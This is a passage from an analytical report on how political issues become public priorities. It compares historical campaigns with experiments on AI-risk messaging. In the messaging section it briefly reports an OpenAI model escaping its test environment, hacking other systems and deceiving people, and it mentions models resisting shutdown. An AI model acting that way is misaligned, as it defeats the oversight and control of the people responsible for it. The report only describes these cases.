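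The New York Times/CBS figure soon fell sharply, and Reason's *Reality Check* (1990) concluded that people worry about drugs while officials and the press constantly warn them, then move on. Gallup's series fell more slowly, to 18% in July 1990 and 8% in March 1992. The July 1990 reading came before Iraq invaded Kuwait, so the Gulf crisis can't have caused the whole decline.

Congress passed the Anti-Drug Abuse Act in October 1986, before concern about drugs peaked and two months after the poll in which 13% named drugs. The act set far harsher minimum sentences for crack than for powder cocaine, and Congress left that difference alone until 2010. This is a mixed lesson for campaigners, because a law written in a hurry can last as long as a well-designed one.

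A political party's campaigning raised the issue of Britain's exit from the European Union (EU). In the decade before 2015, usually no more than about one in ten Britons named Europe among the most important issues in Ipsos's regular polls. The UK Independence Party (UKIP), founded in 1993 to take Britain out of the EU, campaigned throughout that decade. Its support grew when it linked EU membership to immigration, which far more voters ranked highly as an issue and which had increased after the EU admitted eastern European countries in 2004.

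In January 2013 the prime minister, David Cameron, promised a referendum on EU membership if his Conservative Party won the next election. He was worried about losing votes to UKIP and about rebels in his own party, while most voters still cared more about other issues. UKIP came first in the 2014 European Parliament elections with about 27% of the vote. Europe became a leading concern for the wider public only as the 2016 referendum approached, and it dominated issue polls for more than three years afterwards. So the important decision, to hold a referendum, came before the high salience and helped to cause it.

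UKIP's voters were a minority, but politicians could see how many there were and that nearly all wanted the same thing. In the voting model, *s* was small and *p* was close to one. AI risk campaigns have a popular position but no comparable bloc of votes that a party leader would fear losing.

### A campaign that almost everyone had heard of

All of these issues became prominent, or at least worried many more people, so they are little evidence of how often campaigns fail. A useful comparison is Make Poverty History, a coalition of more than 500 British organisations, most of them charities, which called in 2005 for more aid, debt relief and fairer trade for poor countries. Millions of people wore its white wristbands. On 2 July around 225,000 marched through Edinburgh, and the Live 8 concerts on the same day reached a huge television audience.

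Global poverty still never became one of the issues that Britons ranked highest. The campaign had clearly reached enough people, but it ran into the support-priority gap. No disaster made the problem newly visible, and extreme poverty was falling worldwide. On 7 July, during the summit the campaign had targeted, bombers killed 52 people in London, and terrorism dominated the news.

The campaign had some success. Leaders of the G8, a group of eight large economies, agreed to cancel debts of some of the poorest countries and promised much more aid, though several later gave less than they had promised. Britain's prime minister and chancellor already supported most of this. ControlAI hopes for this kind of result, where convinced leaders act without much electoral pressure, but a ban on superintelligence would require far more of those leaders than debt relief did.

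### How much credit campaigns deserve

| Case | Rise in polls | Campaign already running? | Trigger | Conditions worsening? | Aftermath | What led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US civil rights | 1963 | Yes, for years | Birmingham | Not suddenly | Low by 1966; two major laws | Campaign that created events |
| US environment | By 1970 | Yes, but fragmented | Oil spill, Earth Day | Not suddenly | Top-problem mentions fell; lasting laws | Event, then campaign |
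| US drunk driving | 1979–82, in concern | Yes | None nationally | No | Concern lasted; tougher laws | Campaign, with officials |
| US drugs | 1986–89 | Not the main force | Bias's death, crack | In some cities | Fell from 1990; lasting laws | Politicians and news media |
| British climate | 2018–19 | Yes | UN report, mass protests | Gradually | Recovered after 2020; net zero law | Campaign that created events, with help |
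| Britain and the EU | As the referendum neared | Yes, through a party | The referendum | Immigration had risen | High for years; exit | Party |
| Make Poverty History | No major rise | Yes | Summit and concerts | No | Debt relief, aid promises | Campaign without high salience |

Campaigns created or exploited events in three of the seven cases: civil rights, the American environment and the British climate. Drunk driving is the only case where a campaign seems to have led without a national event, and the evidence there shows that people were concerned about the issue, not that they considered it a priority. Politicians played the larger part in raising drugs and EU membership as issues. None of the seven rose through an event alone, though race comes close in Gallup's later figures. In May 1992, after the Los Angeles riots, 15% named race as the top problem, but it otherwise barely registered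 between the end of the 1960s and the 2010s.

The conclusion about civil rights is the most secure, because the timing, the organisers' own plans and Wasow's tests all support it. In the British climate case, the timing fits, but there were too many other causes in the same few months. For the environment, we can safely say little more than that the spill and Earth Day both mattered. The accounts of drunk driving and drugs rest mainly on news coverage and opinion moving together, so a different reading of who followed whom would be defensible.

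Knowing for certain whether campaigning or events drove seven famous cases wouldn't tell a campaigner how likely she is to succeed, because estimating her chances also requires data on issues that never became priorities. Suppose 10 out of 200 issues become national priorities, and 8 of those 10 had large campaigns. If 160 of the 200 issues had large campaigns, the success rate is 5% both with one (8 in 160) and without (2 in 40), so campaigning made no difference. If only 40 issues had large campaigns, the success rate is 20% with one and about 1% without.

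A fairer test would select campaigns without regard to how they ended, for example by listing every cause that has brought more than 100,000 people onto the streets of London or Edinburgh since 2000. That list would include the 2003 march against the Iraq war and the Countryside Alliance's 2002 march. Around 400,000 people joined the 2002 march, many of them to defend fox hunting, but Parliament banned hunting with dogs two years later.

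## Campaigns against dangers that had not yet happened

The marchers in Birmingham, the beaches at Santa Barbara and the bereaved parents in MADD all gave journalists something to film or someone to interview. A campaign against a predicted catastrophe has no victims to show, and usually no indicator that is getting worse. Newspapers can report that unemployment has risen for the third month running, but the death toll from a nuclear war or an AI takeover stays at zero until it happens. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has tried to supply an indicator for nuclear war with its Doomsday Clock, which it moved to seven minutes to midnight in 1980. But the clock records its keepers' judgement, so people who disagree with them can ignore it.

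Experts also dispute the probability of a predicted catastrophe, and time does little to settle the argument. If the risk were 2% a year, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would still be 82%. Sceptics could then cite those ten years against the people who gave the warning.

Even people who think a disaster has a high chance of happening may not worry much about it. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies of American attitudes. In a Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and a Chicago sample put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Yet most people seldom thought about nuclear war, and most did nothing to prevent it.

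Some of AI's low ranking may come from the wording of the survey question. Yeager, Larson and Krosnick found that people rarely named global warming or the environment when asked the standard most-important-problem question. When other respondents were asked for the most serious problem the world would face in the future if nobody did anything to stop it, those two subjects came top. Pollsters could try the same wording for AI. Wording is unlikely to explain all of the low ranking, since only 1% chose AI when Navigator asked about priorities for Congress.

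Harm that has already happened can make a prediction easier to believe. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that participants found catastrophic AI risks plausible only after the researchers added a real example of harm. Even then, they kept bringing up science fiction films, perhaps because the script had mentioned Hollywood.

### The American nuclear freeze

The campaign for a nuclear freeze is probably the closest precedent for an AI risk campaign. American peace groups wanted the United States to unilaterally stop making nuclear weapons. In December 1979, the defence researcher Randall Forsberg urged them to demand instead that the United States and the Soviet Union together stop testing, producing and deploying the weapons. She predicted that most Americans would agree. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" came out in April 1980.

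Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts voted for a freeze that November. Organisers put their headquarters in St Louis to avoid looking like an East Coast peace group. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the proposal. On 12 June, nearly a million people rallied in New York in what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. That autumn, freeze measures were on the ballot in ten states, covering about a third of the national electorate, and passed in nine.

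Americans were already uneasy after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. But Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* attributes the campaign's rapid growth mainly to the government's policies and statements. President Reagan began a large arms build-up in 1981, and members of his administration talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war.

In polls from 1982 and 1983, an average of about 72% of people favoured a nuclear freeze. California's freeze measure passed by a narrower 52% to 48%, after supporters spent about $2 million on advertisements. Far fewer people named nuclear war as the country's most important problem. The table gives Gallup's figures from the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Attitudes toward the most important problem facing the country*. Each person could give up to three answers.

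| Gallup poll | Fear of war, international tensions | Other international problems | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1982 | 3% | 2% | 61% |
| April 1983 | 11% | 2% | 54% |
| October 1983 | 14% | 7% | 41% |
| February 1984 | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| January 1985 | 27% | No figure | 20% |
| April 1987 | 23% | No figure | 13% |
| September 1988 | 5% | 4% | 9% |

The October 1982 poll came four months after the New York rally and about two weeks before most of the state votes. It showed a gap of almost 70 points between support and priority. Fear of war peaked in January 1985, when the campaign was already shrinking. Part of the rise probably comes from Gallup's categories, because the two international categories together already came to about 22% in February 1984. Still, the campaign organised best when few people ranked nuclear war first, and faded when more did. A voter who feared war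 might also have blamed the Soviet Union and supported Reagan's build-up.

Reagan's staff took the freeze seriously anyway. Maar quotes an April 1982 memo warning that it could dominate public debate "at the expense of virtually everything other than jobs". Officials toured the country to argue against the state measures. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets controlled it. In a TIME poll after the November votes, 39% agreed that foreign Communists had "duped" its leaders. Opponents of an AI pause could make a similar accusation about China.

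Reagan also offered frightened voters an alternative to the freeze. In March 1983, while the House of Representatives was debating it, he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against missiles. The House passed a freeze resolution in May by 278 to 149, but the resolution was non-binding and left the American and Soviet governments to decide when and how to stop. Soon afterwards Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected the freeze that autumn.

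Maar argues that politicians used the campaign's popularity while weakening its proposal. The Democrats put a freeze in their 1984 platform, but their presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, didn't make arms control a defining issue, and Reagan won 49 states. News coverage had already fallen sharply. In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, an older disarmament group.

### Whether the freeze changed Reagan's policy

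Wittner thinks the campaign achieved a great deal despite its defeats. In April 1982, soon after two senators introduced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that, if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. He made both statements before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, so they can't have been a response to a friendlier Soviet leader.

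Other historians, including Paul Lettow, emphasise Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons. The American and Soviet governments never negotiated a freeze. They signed their main arms treaties in 1987 and 1991, after the movement had shrunk, and those treaties needed a willing Soviet leader. Wittner replies that Gorbachev credited antiwar movements with influencing his thinking, but a politician's public praise for a movement is fairly weak evidence that it influenced him.

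European protesters have a more specific claim to influence. In November 1981, Reagan offered to cancel new American medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviets scrapped theirs, a proposal known as the "zero option". History News Network reports that an American official told an activist that evening that the idea had come from the protesters' banners. The administration wanted to undercut the protests, and most observers expected the Soviets to refuse. Six years later, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated those missiles.

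There is good evidence that protest changed what Reagan said and offered, but much weaker evidence that it caused the treaties. According to the Wilson Center, the retired American arms negotiator Stan Riveles broadly agreed with Wittner's account but differed on important points.

The freeze is evidence for AI campaigners that millions of people will support a mutual halt to prevent a hypothetical catastrophe. PauseAI's proposed treaty resembles Forsberg's demand in that neither asks one country to stop alone. But two governments owned nearly all the nuclear weapons, and stopping production would have saved them money. Private companies build AI and more than a billion people use it, so a halt would take something away from investors and customers.

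### What The Day After changed

On 20 November 1983, the television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Researchers knew the date in advance, so they could question people beforehand, which is rarely possible with a focusing event. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, put the audience at over 80 million and ran national telephone surveys before and after the film on the same evening, which left little time for other news to influence the answers.

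*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reports surveys of households two weeks before the television film *The Day After* was broadcast and again afterwards. After the broadcast, nuclear war was more salient to people, and they were more likely to intend to join antinuclear activities. But they were less confident that their own actions could help prevent a war, and had less desire to survive one. Many of the changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched. The publicity and arguments around the film probably reached them, so the surveys can't isolate the film's own effect.

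The rise in salience faded after several weeks, according to Fiske's review of research on the film. People telephoned antinuclear groups for information, but they did not flood Congress or the White House with letters. More than a dozen papers found no change in people's views on nuclear policy. Fiske also reports no effect on people's belief in their own political influence, which conflicts with Schofield and Pavelchak's later account. The disagreement matters because a film that frightened people but left them feeling powerless might recruit few activists. In Fiske's review, antinuclear activists differed from other people mainly in how often they thought about nuclear war and in believing they could help prevent it.

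Gallup's figures show no lasting rise either. The two international categories totaled 21% the month before the broadcast and 22% three months after.

Reagan saw the film early and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". His staff listed 26 ways to respond. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC straight after the broadcast to defend the administration's approach. A successful film about AI catastrophe would probably prompt a similar response, with AI companies arguing that it showed why responsible developers had to stay ahead.

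### Whether memories of Hiroshima made the difference

Trippenbach and colleagues say that The Day After affected public opinion and policy. This is in tension with their argument that warnings of extinction are too abstract to mobilise people. They answer that nuclear war wasn't abstract in 1983. People had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War, whereas there is no equivalent experience for AI.

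The debate over nuclear weapons differed from the one over AI in an important way, because the weapons had already destroyed two cities. People argued about whether anyone would use them again, not about whether they worked. With AI, people also dispute whether the technology could cause a catastrophe on that scale.

The evidence for the claim about memory is weaker. If memories had made nuclear war feel personal, people should have pictured it in personal terms. But in the surveys Fiske reviewed, their descriptions contained about twice as much abstract content as concrete, and more about ruined buildings than about injured people. Hiroshima survivors, by contrast, described almost nothing but human misery. Support for a freeze also hardly varied with age, though older Americans remembered the war and so should have been keener on one. Age didn't reliably predict activism either, and older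 people were somewhat more willing to accept the use of nuclear weapons.

The timing also doesn't fit the argument that memory of the war drove the protests. More Americans remembered the war in 1975 than in 1982, but the big antinuclear movement came later, after Reagan's build-up had begun. Memory could still have been a necessary background condition. These surveys don't test the argument in Europe, where many more people had lived through bombing and the protests were also very large.

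Pictures of Hiroshima are not enough to keep nuclear risk salient. FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016) looked for ways to make the issue salient, and Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, still describes low salience and little knowledge among the public. Trippenbach and colleagues could reply that few people alive now remember the war, but this assumes that salience depends on personal memory, and the American evidence from the 1980s gives that assumption little support. The lack of an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima is a handicap for campaigners, though it probably doesn't rule out a mass movement.

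### Genetically modified food in Europe

European opponents of genetically modified (GM) food won more than the freeze campaign did, though they had less evidence of danger. GM crops had caused no disaster, and scientific bodies generally judged approved GM foods to be as safe as ordinary ones.

The European Union (EU) approved imports of American genetically modified (GM) soya in April 1996. Shipments that autumn arrived mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers couldn't tell which they were buying, and Greenpeace protested at the ports. In early 1997 Austria banned a GM maize that the EU had just approved, and 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering. In 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. The potatoes were experimental and the Royal Society later called the research flawed, but by then British newspapers were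 campaigning on the subject. British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own brands. In June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals until the EU tightened its rules. The EU approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004.

Many explanations start with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. British ministers had told people for years that beef was safe. In March 1996, two weeks before the soya decision, they admitted that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in humans. The human disease has since killed about 180 people in Britain. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it gave people a recent example of officials being wrong about food.

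BSE can't fully explain the resistance to GM food. A clearly labelled GM tomato purée went on sale in British supermarkets in February 1996 and kept selling well after the announcement about beef. Austria, one of the first countries to impose a ban, had recorded no cases of BSE. The scare probably made official reassurance harder to believe, especially in Britain, but it doesn't explain where the resistance began.

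Little evidence suggests that GM food ever ranked among Europeans' top national problems. Opponents did not need it to, because shoppers lost almost nothing by refusing GM ingredients, which were no cheaper or tastier than the alternatives. A few supermarket chains, each afraid of losing customers to the others, could then change what most of a country ate without a new law.

The GM case suggests that campaigners can win restrictions on an unproven danger if a scandal in a neighbouring field has discredited official assurances. Harm to children from social media or chatbots might discredit assurances about AI, as BSE did for GM food. But many users would lose something they value by refusing AI. European resistance to GM products also weakened where refusal became expensive, and farmers continued to import GM soya as animal feed. Europeans could also avoid GM food while Americans ate it,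 but a European ban on superintelligence wouldn't protect Europe from a system built elsewhere.

### Pandemic warnings before 2020

Pandemic preparedness had plenty of expert support but no mass movement. The British government's public risk register had ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest threats since 2008. In 2019 American officials rehearsed their response to an imaginary flu pandemic that began in China. That September, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people.

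Few voters treated pandemic preparedness as a priority, and attention rose and fell with each outbreak. Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency money for Ebola in December 2014. But annual federal funding for hospital preparedness fell by nearly half between the early 2000s and 2020, and the government never fully replaced the protective masks it had handed out during the 2009 flu pandemic. In April 2020, when it was too late to prepare, 45% of Americans told Gallup that the coronavirus was the country's most important problem.

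Politicians sometimes acted without much public pressure. In 2005 President George W. Bush read a history of the 1918 flu and ordered a national pandemic plan. He asked Congress for $7.1 billion that November, and it approved $3.8 billion in December. The book wasn't the only influence, since bird flu was in the news and Hurricane Katrina had just exposed how badly the government handled disasters. The case is still encouraging for ControlAI, which hopes to convince leaders directly, but much of the preparation lapsed under later governments, which had no organised group of voters to answer to.

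The case fits the claim that expert warnings don't produce lasting action when an issue has low salience. It doesn't prove that public pressure would have saved many lives, since the United States had one of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries even though the Global Health Security Index had ranked it the best-prepared country in the world in October 2019.

Hardly anyone opposed pandemic preparedness, but it was easy to postpone. Restrictions on AI would cost powerful companies a lot of money, so public pressure strong enough to keep a mask stockpile full might still be far too weak to halt frontier AI development.

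## Experiments on whether AI risk messages move people to act

Researchers can test whether campaigners should talk about human extinction by giving different messages to randomly chosen groups and comparing their responses. This is more direct than looking to historical movements, none of which is close enough to AI to settle the question. A message might change what people believe about a danger, which policies they want, how highly they rank the issue, or whether they act on it. Since 2024, several teams have tested messages about AI, mostly in online surveys, and most of their results concern beliefs and policy preferences.

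### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some critics think extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States.

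Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, each with a short introduction. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. These changes are small, about 6 or 7% of the scale's range, but people saw only five headlines.

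Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms too. In the second, people who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop is the critics' best evidence, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, some will look significant by luck. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such fall.

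So campaigners have little reason to avoid talking about extinction for fear of harming other AI causes. But participants thought present harms were more likely than extinction, even right after reading about extinction.

### Which messages people prefer

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues at the Seismic Foundation tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to learn which AI harms would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set.

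Jobs did best on average, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and people more often picked the other three themes as least compelling. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from calling everything important. But it gives only relative results, so some theme had to come last even if all 18 messages would have moved people to act. The test also had no control group to show whether any of them did.

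It also counts everyone's preferences equally, although a campaign may depend on a small minority. Suppose a jobs message would get 2% of people to write to their representative, while an extinction message would get 3% to write but seem far-fetched to most of the others. The jobs message would win the test but bring in fewer letters. ControlAI relies on a few thousand active supporters, so a message that appeals strongly to a few people could suit it better than one that appeals mildly to many.

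With only three messages per theme, one badly chosen message can also change a theme's position. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme would have averaged zero, because people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst.

Although the jobs message did well, people in the foundation's focus groups rarely saw the danger to jobs as a political issue. They cared a great deal about work, but many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position.

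### Which harms make people willing to act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches social movements, ran a trial more relevant to campaigners. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support projects, the lab described a "mobilization gap" between people's concern about AI and their participation in campaigns. For the trial, released in March 2026, the lab randomised 3,467 British adults, had them read about AI harms, and then measured how willing they were to act.

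Environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index of willingness to act, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38, and human extinction 14. The index probably shows how each harm compared with the highest scorer, since the top score is exactly 100. The scores aren't percentages of people.

Extinction came last in two quite different tests in two countries. The results were much less consistent on what should replace it, so the case against leading with extinction is stronger than the case for any particular alternative. Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one, and the Seismic Foundation had not tested an environmental message. Children did well in the American test, while the British trial covered relationships more generally.

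More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. That overall rate is high, but it doesn't show that the message about extinction produced fewer signatures than the one about the environment. The lab's funding proposal planned for eight groups. If the final trial kept that number, each group had about 430 people, and a difference in signing rates between two groups would have to be about 6 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

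People may not act on the AI harm that frightens them most. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on a London protest, mentions research by the same lab that found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Environmental harms may be better at moving people to act because people can see how to respond, such as by objecting to a data centre near their home. It is harder to think of a similar first step against superintelligence or a robot army.

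In an online experiment about AI and energy use, Brodeur also found that negative environmental messages raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies, while positive messages raised support for subsidies and interest in AI-enabled appliances. It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. This is mildly discouraging for campaigns that rely on expert messengers, though a scientist talking about electricity is weak evidence of how people would respond to AI developers who say they fear AI.

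### Petition signing after a warning about jobs

The most detailed evidence on action comes from Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants read one of three invented statements by a politician, or no statement. All three were about the economy, and none mentioned extinction.

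The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised to promote AI and automation. The balanced one described the future as uncertain, and promised both to protect workers and to promote AI and automation. People had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so they must have taken in at least some of it.

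Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The petitions matched the three statements, so one asked for more support for AI. The table shows each statement's effect in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
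|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement increased support for intervention but did not detectably increase willingness to sign. A small increase is still possible, because the margin of error on the difference between groups of this size is about 2.5 points.

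Only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced people's willingness to sign, although the paper's subtitle is "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential". The experiment therefore gives campaigners no reason to think that warnings about AI put people off.

Even the balanced statement did campaigners little harm, because nearly all of its effect came from people who would otherwise have signed the petition in favour of AI. The optimistic statement is more worrying, since it reduced willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 2.3 percentage points. Only 17% of the control group had chosen that petition, so a few paragraphs put off about one in seven of its likely supporters. An industry campaign about new jobs and higher productivity might do the same on a larger scale.

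Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did so after the survey gave them a link. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so they can't say whether the pessimistic statement led to more signatures.

The choice of message is unlikely to explain such a large gap between this 3% and the quarter who signed in the British trial. Battiston and colleagues' participants had to finish a long survey and then go to another website, where their names would be public. Making it easy to act may matter more to a campaign than choosing the right harm to emphasize.

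The change in policy views did not appear to last. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no difference between the groups. If those people were spread evenly across the groups, the follow-up would probably have detected an effect as large as the original 6.7 points but could easily have missed one of 3 points. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump won the American presidential election and Germany's government collapsed, so people had other major news to think about.

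### The psychological case against extinction messages

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. One comes from terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of their own death react defensively, clinging to their existing beliefs and dismissing the reminder. A blunt warning that everyone will die could get attention, but most people might then dismiss it.

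They also argue that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every month is about 4,000 times larger after a year, but few people would guess a number that high. Scenarios in which AI systems speed up their own development therefore seem unrealistic, and people who find them unrealistic see no urgency.

Finally, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people engage more easily with information they can relate to themselves. A parent can imagine losing a child, but nobody has a memory that helps them imagine an AI takeover, except perhaps from films. They point to online searches for "AI regulation", which stayed close to zero until August 2025, when news outlets covered suicides linked to chatbots. Searches for "AI extinction" had remained very low even after the Center for AI Safety's well-publicised statement in 2023.

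The researchers acknowledge that they inferred all this from work in other fields, and that no experiment has shown that these mechanisms operate in messages about AI. Search data are a weak substitute because someone may look up a subject out of curiosity and forget it the next day.

In their own message test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, though both should remind people of death about as much. This counts against fear of death as the main problem, as does the nuclear freeze campaign, which grew very large with a message about mass death. The test result is easier to reconcile with the argument about abstractness, since people know what a bomb is.

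### Whether plain honesty works better

ControlAI responds that most people still haven't heard the danger explained plainly, so the lack of a mass movement can't show that plain explanations fail. The conversations ControlAI relies on are very different from a headline or a one-line survey message.

Some evidence supports the claim that many people haven't heard the argument. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) reports that awareness has been rising faster than in the previous two years. The post suggests, as a guess, that more capable AI and a summer of news about AI systems escaping control may have caused the rise. If the 34% figure is right, about two-thirds of Americans are still unaware of the danger, but tens of millions are aware of it. Yet only around 1% name AI as the country's top priority.

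Longer explanations do seem to affect people, at least by their own account. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a small pilot in which participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned (21% much more), and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These figures almost certainly overstate the effect, because people who have just read a warning can guess what answer the author hopes for, and many will give it. Hoes and Gilardi used a much safer method, comparing the answers of people who had and hadn't read the headlines, and found small shifts.

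More than 100 British parliamentarians have publicly backed ControlAI's campaign. None of the experiments here was designed to test lawmakers, who may respond differently from the people surveyed. They read briefings as part of their job, and their power over AI policy gives them less reason to feel helpless about extinction. But the endorsements don't show how many lawmakers the campaign persuaded, because ControlAI chose whom to approach and some of those who signed may already have been worried. ControlAI could get better evidence by briefing a random half of a list of lawmakers first and comparing what both halves say and do over the next few months.

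The evidence so far supports the Seismic Foundation's position for short messages to the general public. ControlAI's strategy depends on its claim about long, frank conversations, but that claim remains largely untested.

### Whether new supporters would back limits on frontier AI

A campaign that recruits people by appealing to concerns about jobs or children may attract supporters who would settle for retraining or an age limit on chatbots.

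Trippenbach and colleagues reply that laws against everyday harms can also help against larger ones. Their examples are safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for developers, and protection for whistleblowers. A government might introduce these after a scandal about children, then use the same inspectors and legal powers to deal with catastrophic risks. They compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy eventually came together.

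They admit that this won't happen automatically. A campaign could get no further than parental controls, or provoke companies into organising against it. An audit of how a chatbot talks to teenagers wouldn't necessarily check whether a model would resist being shut down. Even a full set of these measures would fall well short of the worldwide halt PauseAI wants.

Battiston and colleagues' results give some reason for concern. Their pessimistic statement made people more likely to want politicians to act, but it raised support for constraints on big technology companies only slightly, and the optimistic statement raised it by a similar amount. People who read the pessimistic statement became more supportive of taxing robots than those who read the optimistic one. Such a tax might help factory workers, but it has little to do with limiting frontier AI. The researchers didn't ask about a pause.

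The London protest in February 2026 shows how mixed such a coalition can be. Transformer reports that the protest peaked at about 300 people, up from a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. PauseAI organised it with a new group, Pull the Plug, which wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. Many marchers talked about data centres and water. Three picture-book authors and illustrators objected to AI companies using their work, and a musician wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses. The broader appeal probably helped turnout, but a citizens' assembly could listen to all of these people and still decide against a pause.

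Campaigners can combine several harms in one message, though. Engagious, an American research firm, tested messages on conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026, using focus groups in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. It found that a three-step story worked with all four groups. The story began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its isolated test environment, hacked other systems and engaged in deception, before turning to catastrophe.

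This order fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people can worry more about extinction without worrying less about present harms. New supporters also learn early what the campaign is really about. But focus groups are small, and Engagious was testing support for safety guardrails, which are much more popular than a halt.

Part of the movement has already broadened its message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that public figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders endorsed a declaration on AI whose priorities include human control and accountability for AI companies. The declaration may attract more people because it is broad, but it doesn't show whether its supporters would stay united if someone proposed a limit on training powerful systems.

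### Better tests of priority and action

None of these results shows that a message made people rank AI above issues such as inflation or health care. The maximum difference test ranked messages about AI against one another. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the importance of other societal issues, but their article concentrates on beliefs about AI. Future researchers could ask the most-important-problem question after the message and again a month later. They would need large samples because so few people name AI.

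Experiments that measure petition signing also need large samples. If 3% of people normally sign and a better message raises that to 4%, researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Signing takes a minute or two, so it is weak evidence that someone would vote differently or keep writing to a lawmaker.

Campaigns could run some of these tests at little cost. If ControlAI sent half of its 180,000 subscribers an email about extinction and the other half an email about jobs, it could detect a difference of about 0.2 percentage points in the share who contacted their lawmakers. The result would apply only to people who had already joined a mailing list about superintelligence.

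To learn about everyone else, a campaign could show different advertisements to random groups of strangers and, some months later, ask everyone who signed up to write to a lawmaker in support of the same limit on frontier AI. Suppose that, for the same money, a jobs advertisement recruits 1,000 people and an extinction advertisement recruits 300. If 5% of the jobs recruits and 30% of the extinction recruits write, the jobs advertisement produces 50 letters and the extinction advertisement produces 90. The jobs advertisement would produce more letters only if over 9% of its recruits wrote.

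## How salience changes what governments do

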